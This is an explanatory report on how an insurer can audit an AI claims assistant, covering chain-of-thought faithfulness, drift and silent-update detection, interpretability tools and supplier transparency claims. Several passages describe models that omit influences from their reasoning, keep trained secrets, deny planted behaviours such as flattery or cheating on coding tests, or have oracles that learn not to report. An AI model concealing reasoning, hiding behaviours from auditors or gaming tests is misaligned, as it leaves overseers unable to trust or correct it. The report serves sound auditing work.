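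The experiment used preferences on matters such as politics and ethics, and the models may handle a policy limit differently. A clause is also an explicit reason that the assistant has to cite. The results are more worrying for factors that should not affect a claim, such as a note in the file that the customer complains often.

### When reasoning text is still informative

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that reasoning text can be informative even if it is not fully faithful. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar argument for monitoring, according to Young's *Lie to Me*. Reasoning text that omits some influences on the model's answer can still reveal others, and a monitor only needs it to reveal problems often enough to be useful.

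The argument for relying on a model's chain of thought is strongest for tasks that the model cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. If it has to work through several dates and amendments to decide which clause applies, an error will probably be visible in the text. A hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, needs no working out, so the model can follow it without mentioning it. Most hint experiments use hints this easy to follow, so they may understate how useful chains of thought are for difficult work.

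However, models can increasingly complete tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can complete many more tasks this way than earlier models could, and that its chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in unrelated text, which suggests that written reasoning remains useful for tasks that depend on it. A model almost certainly doesn't need written reasoning to compare 45 days with a 30-day limit, so the written reasoning behind the disputed letter could be short or incomplete even if the model handled the comparison properly.

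Gema and colleagues tested how much the chain of thought helps an AI monitor detect that an answer follows a preference. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the monitor, it helped detectably only when the cue was in the user's message. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it also helped when the cue was in a tool result. The insurer would probably care most about influences from documents, and reading the chain of thought did not measurably help the newer monitor detect those.

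A model's chain of thought can be selective about which influences it mentions. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. If other models behave similarly, a chain of thought may be more useful for detecting a bad influence than for identifying the information that led to a correct answer.

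An insurer with an open-weight model can test whether a particular reasoning step affected the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues shortened chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. The insurer could take the saved reasoning for the disputed claim, change "the limit is 30 days" to "the limit is 60 days", and have the model write the letter from there. If the model still refuses the claim in nearly every run, that sentence probably had little effect on the result. If it stops refusing, the sentence can affect the result, though the 30-day clause in the input may also have influenced it. Customers can't run this test when a provider returns only summaries, because they don't have the original reasoning text.

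### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Even an accurate chain of thought helps a claims handler only if they can follow it. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find errors in an example. Several found the text too long or repetitive, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions, partly because later steps revised earlier ones. The researchers then built a tool that maps the steps and flags possible errors. The 16 people they interviewed about the tool found it helpful, but this was not a controlled trial, so it does not show how many more errors a claims handler would catch with it.

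Controlled experiments with simpler explanations give some reason for caution. In 2025, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues published an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

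Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a 2023 study in which people solved mazes with help from an AI system. On hard mazes, checking a highlighted route took much less effort than finding one, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers. But in a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged reviews and answered questions from law school admission tests, explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's advice even when it was wrong.

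These experiments tested volunteers on short tasks, whereas claims handlers have a queue of letters and a professional duty to get them right. None of the experiments tested the long chains of thought that current models produce. They still give the insurer a reason to be careful about what it shows beside a draft. A persuasive paragraph about why the exclusion applies may make the handler more likely to approve the draft. Showing the clause, its effective dates and the date of loss side by side would let the handler see within seconds that a 30-day limit does not apply to a loss on 10 February.

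The insurer could test this before choosing a design by giving handlers a mix of correct and deliberately wrong drafts, assigning the explanation at random, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct drafts they reject. Asking handlers whether they find the explanation helpful would not be enough, because people can like an explanation that makes them less careful.

### What the insurer can tell the customer

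Suppose the insurer has a saved reasoning summary for the disputed letter that reads, "The property was unoccupied for 45 days, exceeding the 30-day limit, so the exclusion applies." The insurer also has the full audit record from 3 March. These records support some statements to the customer better than others.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| "The assistant received the 30-day wording and did not receive the 60-day wording." | The saved input proves this without any reasoning text |
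| "A summary of the assistant's reasoning referred to the 30-day limit." | True as a description of the record |
| "The assistant drafted a refusal because of the 30-day limit." | Plausible, but the summary alone is not enough; the insurer should test what happens when the limit changes |
| "The assistant did not take your previous complaints into account." | A summary that leaves them out does not establish this |
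| "We refused your claim under clause 4." | The handler's decision and the letter establish this |

If the summary mentioned the customer's previous complaints, the insurer should investigate, for example by removing them from the saved input and repeating the request. The mention alone would not prove that the complaints affected the draft. A summary that does not mention them is much weaker evidence about their effect, because the model may not have reported their influence, or the summary may have left it out.

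Where the law entitles the customer to an explanation, the insurer should not paste in the summary, or any explanation the assistant writes in April, as the reason for the decision. A handler can use such an explanation as a first draft, but must check every statement in it against the record, as with any other text the assistant produces.

The audit record is enough for the insurer to answer this customer. The insurer can write that the assistant prepared the letter from an outdated version of clause 4, that a handler approved the letter, and that the insurer is withdrawing the refusal and reconsidering the claim under the 60-day limit.

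## Testing behaviour and examining the model's internals

Withdrawing a refusal deals with one customer's complaint, but the insurer still doesn't know how often the assistant refuses claims it should pay, or whether next month's model will behave like this month's. It can learn a good deal about both with only black-box access, by sending the assistant claims whose correct outcome it already knows and counting how often the assistant gets them right. An insurer that runs its own model can also examine the model's internals, although this has so far helped less than one might expect.

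### Fixed cases and chance differences

A fixed set of such claims lets the insurer compare one version of the assistant with the next. Say the share of refusals rises from 12% to 17% after an update. Whether this is more than chance depends on the number of claims, through the standard error of the difference:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of claims. With 400 claims for each version, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the rise of five points is two standard errors. If the versions had the same true refusal rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. With 100 claims each, the standard error is five points and such a gap would appear about 31% of the time, so the insurer could conclude very little.

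Even with 400 claims, a true rise from 12% to 17% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the insurer would need roughly 770 claims per version.

The formula assumes that each version gets a different sample of claims. If both versions get the same 400, the insurer can compare them claim by claim. Refusals rise from 48 to 68 in both of these examples:

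| | Mostly one direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before, refused now | 24 | 60 |
| Refused before, paid now | 4 | 40 |
| Share of outcomes that changed | 7% | 25% |
| Difference in standard errors | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The last row is the difference between the first two rows divided by the square root of their sum, for example 20/√28. The evidence of a shift towards refusal is much stronger in the first column, although the overall rates are identical.

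*RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, uses the share of changed outcomes as a simple measure of drift. Somebody should read the claims whose outcomes changed. A high share is not necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a refusal that now cites the wrong clause. Some outcomes will also change by chance, so the insurer should run the old version twice to see how often its outcomes differ between runs. *RADE* recommends testing on fresh cases as well as the fixed set.

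### Pairs that differ in one fact

The insurer can test whether a particular fact influences the assistant by writing two copies of a claim that differ only in that fact. One copy might include a note that the customer complains often. If the assistant refuses the copy with the note more often across many such pairs, the note is affecting its decisions.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used this design to test models that decide how much to invest in a startup. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025 and September 2026, Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1, with 5,400 requests each time. Founders from elite universities received an average of €16,950 more than others in the first test and €12,966 more in the second. French names had an advantage over White American names in the first test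 but not in the second.

Facchini measured nine effects of this kind. Tested together, they differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. That test is strict partly because running many tests produces false alarms. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. To correct for this, Facchini required the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006. The change for French names had a p-value of 0.015.

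The other reason is that the 5,400 requests used only 36 names, six of them French. When Facchini treated every request as independent evidence, the change for French names looked highly significant (p < 0.001), but repeating a name does not show how the model treats other names. Rerunning the insurer's own pairs of claims has the same limitation.

A new model can also show an old bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk. The insurer should therefore compare how often the assistant recommends payment as well as how much it recommends.

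Facchini argues that companies should repeat an audit when the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals. That is sensible, but a deployer can't always tell when a model has changed. Only one of the four models from the 2025 test was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later, and its behaviour had changed. Facchini could not determine whether the provider had altered the model or only the way it ran.

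### Blocking updates and detecting silent ones

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers treat a new model version like any other software update. The deployer writes rules for the model's behaviour, and if an update breaks one, an automatic gate blocks it until somebody has reviewed it. For example, the insurer could require every refusal to cite a clause in force on the date of loss. The gate works for changes the insurer makes itself, such as a new system prompt or a move to a newer dated model, but it can't block a change the provider makes to the model behind an existing name.

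In *Silent Updates* (2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all offered versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the provider's published safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months.

Testing a model on hundreds of claims every hour to catch changes in its behaviour would be expensive. It is cheaper to send the model very short prompts and run the full set of claims only when its output changes.

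Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

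$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of different tokens, and the two *a* terms are the average log probabilities of token *i* in each period. If "Hello" moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and "Hi" from −1.2 to −1.0, then *S* is (0.4 + 0.2)/2, or 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is large, an auditor can run a permutation test, which pools the replies from both periods, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates *S*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of 1,000 shuffles give 0.3 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model or the system running it has probably changed.

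The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method called Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services, each a particular model from a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but would not give details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

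Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the tokens themselves. Their method uses prompts for which two tokens are so nearly tied that the model's first token varies even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The method works as follows:

1. Send many short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce different answers.
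2. Send each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send five of them three times each and compare the results with the record.

If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three replies will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is 1 in 1,024, so using several prompts prevents most false alarms.

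The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. The study covered inexpensive services. The method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. The same problem could arise with the many leading models that now hide their reasoning, unless the customer can switch the reasoning off.

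If an outside company hosts an open-weight model for the insurer, the insurer can compare the hosted model with its own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the hosted model's answers against a set of answers from the insurer's copy. If the models are the same, high, middle and low ranks should be equally common. The test is designed to work even if a dishonest provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests.

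The insurer should read its contract before starting any of this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restricted benchmarking or had broader terms on competing products, which might cover benchmarking too.

### Reading a model's activations

When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. Customers of a hosted model never receive these lists, but an insurer that runs an open-weight model can save them. Researchers have several ways of trying to work out what the activations represent.

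The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether some fact is present. The insurer could collect activations from claims in which the model received the 30-day clause and others in which it received the 60-day clause, then fit a formula to tell them apart:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* and *b* are numbers the software learns, and *p* is the estimated probability that the model received the 30-day clause. The insurer then has to test the probe on new claims, because if all the examples with the old clause were January losses, the probe might have learned to detect January losses rather than the clause.

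Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe a similar weakness in their own probes. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". The probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the model was discussing something unrelated. But the probes were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so they may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word.

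A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it. To find out whether it is, the insurer would have to alter the activation along the direction the probe found and see whether the draft changes.

A probe can find only what somebody has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns without being told what they are. It turns each activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

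$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training adjusts the tables *W* and the constants *b* to keep the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original while keeping few entries of *f* active. Each entry of *f* is called a feature. A person or another model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example, "insurance exclusions".

Training an autoencoder requires activations from a large amount of text, but developers have published trained ones for some models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The rebuilding error measures how much information the features lose, but not whether their labels are right. For example, a feature labelled "insurance exclusions" might respond to any sentence containing "except". A reviewer can check a label by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and by switching the feature off to see whether the output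 changes as expected.

### Descriptions in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine. Software inserts saved activations into the oracle's input, followed by a question such as whether the text that produced them was positive. Training used about a million examples and took 10 hours of graphics-chip time for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

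Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary activation, so the researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle did worse when it was trained on the very model it would inspect. For the models whose secrets were easiest to read, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside this last oracle, so it had received the information but had apparently learned not to report it. To inspect its fine-tuned letter-writing model, the insurer should therefore use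 an oracle trained on the original model. It should also not treat an oracle's failure to report something as proof that it is absent.

The gap between 21% and 94% is partly due to how the researchers trained the secrets into the models. Karvonen and colleagues tested models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation, while the models behind the 94% figure were trained only on the word game.

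Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add a way to check descriptions without knowing the right answer. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A close match shows that the description contains real information about the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that every statement is true. The two models train together, so they could come to rely on wording that helps with rebuilding but misleads a human reader.

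### Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original

An insurer that kept the original weights can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$$\delta=\bar h_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar h_{\text{original}}$$

The bars indicate averages over many prompts. Both averages use the same prompts, so most of the prompts' effect cancels out and the difference mainly reflects the fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva fed this difference through the model's final layer to see which words it favoured. For models that were giving hints, the secret word ranked high.

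Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to an oracle, which could tell from a harmless prompt that one model had been trained on risky financial advice. But this finding was mostly about the subject of the training data, and the insurer already knows it trained its model on claim letters. It needs to know whether the model has also become, for example, more suspicious of customers, which is harder to detect.

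The insurer should also measure how large a difference arises by chance. It could train a second adapter on the same letters in a different order and ignore any difference that appears in only one of the two comparisons. Comparing the two models' written answers is worth trying first, because a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues reports that simple methods based on language models are competitive for finding differences between models.

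### How often do audits find hidden behaviour?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many of these tools on the same task in *AuditBench*. For each of 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods.

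An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if another AI model judged at least one of them correct.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
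| Chat and generating the user's side of a conversation, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the investigator worked alone, it used the same techniques poorly. It never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. Although the tools are black-box, some customers cannot use them because they need more control over the input than some hosted services allow.

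White-box tools helped with some models but not others. Among models given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. They lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points for models given the stronger training.

Results varied widely between cases. One model argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts when chatting with the model, eight when using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 when using an activation oracle. In another case, the autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems. This was a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator did not follow it up.

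These rates are probably a poor guide to what an insurer would find in its own model. The researchers planted each behaviour with narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces, but a real fault may be more diffuse. The main results also come from one base model and a small investigator, and the researchers expect stronger agents to use their tools better. The scoring was generous because the investigator had ten guesses. A real auditor would not know which guess was right and would have to test them all.

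Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts. The insurer could reasonably copy the most successful approach by having one model write hundreds of varied requests and then checking the answers for anything odd. If it finds nothing, it has some reassurance but not proof.

### Monitors inside AI companies

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks into understandable components and describe how these combine to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical.

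One difficulty with the older tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that their outputs are complex and need interpretation. For example, a sparse autoencoder may report dozens of active features for every token, and somebody still has to work out what they mean together. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team.

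Lindsey gives two other reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. And when models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, investigators have needed to know what was causing the behaviour at the time.

Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools that turn activations into text on models in use. These monitors can detect signs of bad behaviour that the model's output does not describe, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The insurer can't run them on a hosted Claude model. Even if it could, a monitor designed to catch deception or sabotage would probably not flag a letter that applied the wrong version of a clause by mistake.

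### Models designed to be interpretable

Some developers try to build models that are easier to understand from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with 8 billion weights that the company says can trace any token in its output to the input, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. If this works as described, the insurer could click on "30 days" in a draft and see which clause, concepts and training texts led to it.

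A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* describes the design as a model whose final activations pass through a sparse autoencoder before it chooses a token. In a design like this, the score for each possible token is a sum:

$$z_t=\sum_k c_k\,a_{k,t}+r_t$$

Here *c* is the strength of concept *k*, *a* is how much that concept favours token *t*, and *r* is anything the concepts do not capture. One can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score for "30". But most of the model's computation happens before this step, and the sum does not explain why the model activated those concepts.

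Guide Labs appears to have trained the model to match its concepts to human labels. The post also argues that this could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) offers some evidence against that objection. It describes suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, so that the model writes something else. If suppressing a concept changes the answer, the concept has some causal effect. But chosen examples do not show how often this works, or whether the label describes everything the concept does. A fuller test would suppress many concepts across many prompts, compare each with an unrelated concept of similar strength, and have people who had not seen the labels predict the results.

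The company's claims fall into three groups:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Steerling performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data | Guide Labs' comparison of test results |
| Suppressing a concept can change what the model writes | Guide Labs' demonstrations |
| The model can trace any token to its input, concepts and training data | A description of the design; being able to produce a trace does not show that the trace is correct |

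Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also reports that the concepts became clearer as the company increased the computing power used to train its models a thousandfold. This would be important if it holds for much larger models, because developers have often assumed that making models interpretable makes them perform worse.

The insurer couldn't use Steerling for claim letters as it stands. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says it is a base model, which means nobody has trained it to follow instructions. The insurer would have to do that training itself, then check that the concept labels were still accurate.

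### Tracing an answer to training data

A few developers publish all the text their models trained on. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which searches this text for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. If an OLMo model wrote an unusual exclusion clause, OLMoTrace might find the same wording on a page from another insurer's website. The match would be good evidence that the model had seen the clause, but not that it had copied it from that page, since it could have learned the wording elsewhere or received it in the prompt. The tool will also miss a source that the model has paraphrased.

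Other methods estimate influence rather than looking for matching words. A training step on letter *A* also changes the model's loss on another text, *B*, by approximately:

$$\Delta L(B)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(B)\cdot\nabla L(A)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the fine-tuning formula. If the two lists of slopes point in similar directions, training on *A* lowers the loss on *B*, so the model becomes more likely to write *B*. TracIn, a method published in 2020, adds up this quantity over saved stages of training.

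For a model trained on trillions of tokens, this calculation takes a great deal of compute and the results are hard to verify. The insurer's case is easier because it has all 10,000 letters and a small adapter. If its fine-tuned model keeps writing "30 days", the insurer can rank the letters by their estimated influence on that phrase, remove the top few hundred, train a new adapter and see whether the habit weakens. For comparison, it should also train an adapter with the same number of randomly chosen letters removed. If the model still writes "30 days" equally often with either adapter, the ranking did not identify the cause, or the habit was already in the original model.

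## Judging a supplier's transparency claims

The insurer can compare two adapters because it has the letters and the weights. When it buys a finished product, it must rely almost entirely on the supplier's own account, as most of the UK financial firms in the regulators' survey do. That account usually includes words such as "explainable" and "auditable", which have no agreed meaning in marketing material. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that AI developers rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. A customer can partly solve this problem by turning each broad claim into a narrower one and testing that.

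### Five common claims

IBM has marketed watsonx.governance, its software for overseeing AI systems, as a way to speed up "responsible, transparent and explainable AI workflows". "Explainable" here describes the workflow, such as who approved a model and which tests it passed, rather than the model's answers. Other suppliers use the word to mean that a product provides citations or a reasoning summary or, in a few cases, that its model was designed to be interpretable. The customer should therefore ask exactly what the product explains.

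"Auditable" often means only that the product keeps a log. Anthropic, for example, promoted audit logs for security and compliance monitoring when it launched its enterprise plan in 2024. A log of who signed in or changed a setting is useful for security, but it would not have settled the insurer's dispute. A log can also have gaps that the customer cannot see, as Copilot's did until 2025. A quick test is to try to reconstruct a letter from last week using only the exported records.

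When Microsoft launched 365 Copilot in 2023, it described the product as "grounded in your business data". The letter of 3 March would have met that description, even though it was based on the wrong version of clause 4.

OpenAI has told business customers "You own and control your data", and it backs this with some fairly specific promises, such as not training on business data by default. But a court can limit that control. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. From May to September the order also covered companies using OpenAI's programming interface, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt. Two businesses given the same assurance could therefore have had different results when they deleted data.

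Meta called Llama 3.1 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model" in 2024. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights, but Meta did not publish the training data, and the licence required the very largest companies to ask for separate permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, disputes Meta's use of the term.

| Claim | Narrow statement that may be true | Broader statement that does not follow | Test or document that would settle it |
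|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable" | The product shows sources, factors or a reasoning summary with each answer | The explanation gives what produced the answer | Change the stated reason in the input, repeat the request and see whether the answer changes |
| "Auditable" | The product logs users, times and files | The customer can reconstruct any answer | Reconstruct one past answer from the exported log, including the passages and versions used |
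| "Answers grounded in your data" | The product searches the customer's files and gives the model the results | Every statement has support from a document that was in force | Run dated cases with known results, and change a figure in the documents to see whether the answer follows |
| "You control your data" | The customer can delete files, and the provider does not train on them by default | Deletion removes every copy immediately, whatever a court orders | A list of every place that holds a copy, with a deletion time for each and any exceptions |
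| "Open" | Anyone can download the weights under a stated licence | Anyone can inspect the training data, or run the supplier's whole product | The licence, the training-data documentation and a list of the parts that stay closed |

A supplier that can't say which narrow statement it means probably hasn't tested any of them.

### Certificates, security reports and system cards

Suppliers often back these claims with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. To meet it, a supplier must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. The supplier must also write a statement of applicability, listing the standard's controls and which ones it uses. An outside body checks all this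 and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for a model. A supplier could meet the standard after recording the risk that its assistant may use outdated clauses, making someone responsible for that risk and scheduling a fix for the next quarter. The assistant would keep applying the 30-day limit until the fix arrived. The certificate is still some evidence that the supplier has someone responsible for dealing with such a fault. The insurer should check that the certificate covers the product on offer, and ask for the statement of applicability.

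In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the exceptions the accountant found. If the report covers only security, the insurer can learn from it who could have accessed its claims files, but not how good the drafts are.

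System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, include tests of behaviour, many of which concern severe risks. For the GPT-5.6 card, Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that developers and users do not share, according to its *Scheming research*. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic described its own alignment tests as covering difficult or high-stakes simulated situations "rather than ordinary use cases", a category that includes drafting a claim letter.

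Cards can be frank. In one, Anthropic disclosed that some training had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. But a card describes a model without the insurer's documents, prompt and tools, and customers of a hosted model can't confirm that the card describes the model answering their requests.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The index, now in its third and latest edition, has 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model (34), the model and its release (30), and what happens after release (36). Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

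The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The scores behind this fall are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. However, leaving out those two would raise the average only to about 45.5, and six companies scored lower than the year before, with losses ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure probably did get worse, but by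 less than the headline figures suggest.

Developers that offered downloadable weights were not reliably transparent about other things. Among these developers, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The individual indicators are more useful to a deployer than the total. Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, but one of those two was the policy on retaining and deleting data, which may matter more to an insurer than most of the others. Other indicators cover change logs, system prompts and whether customers receive a compressed version of the model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a customer can't tell how much of a high score came from questions the model had already seen.

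The index measures disclosure, so a developer could earn a point by publishing a bad result. It is also a year old, and most of the companies have replaced their main models since.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers argue that they can't publish everything. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. In October it gave METR what it called employee-like access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require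 redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, a broader right than the October terms give it. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

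British MPs then asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a related METR report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The arrangement is voluntary, and the company chooses its evaluators. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also helps businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report,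 and no settled way to fund them.

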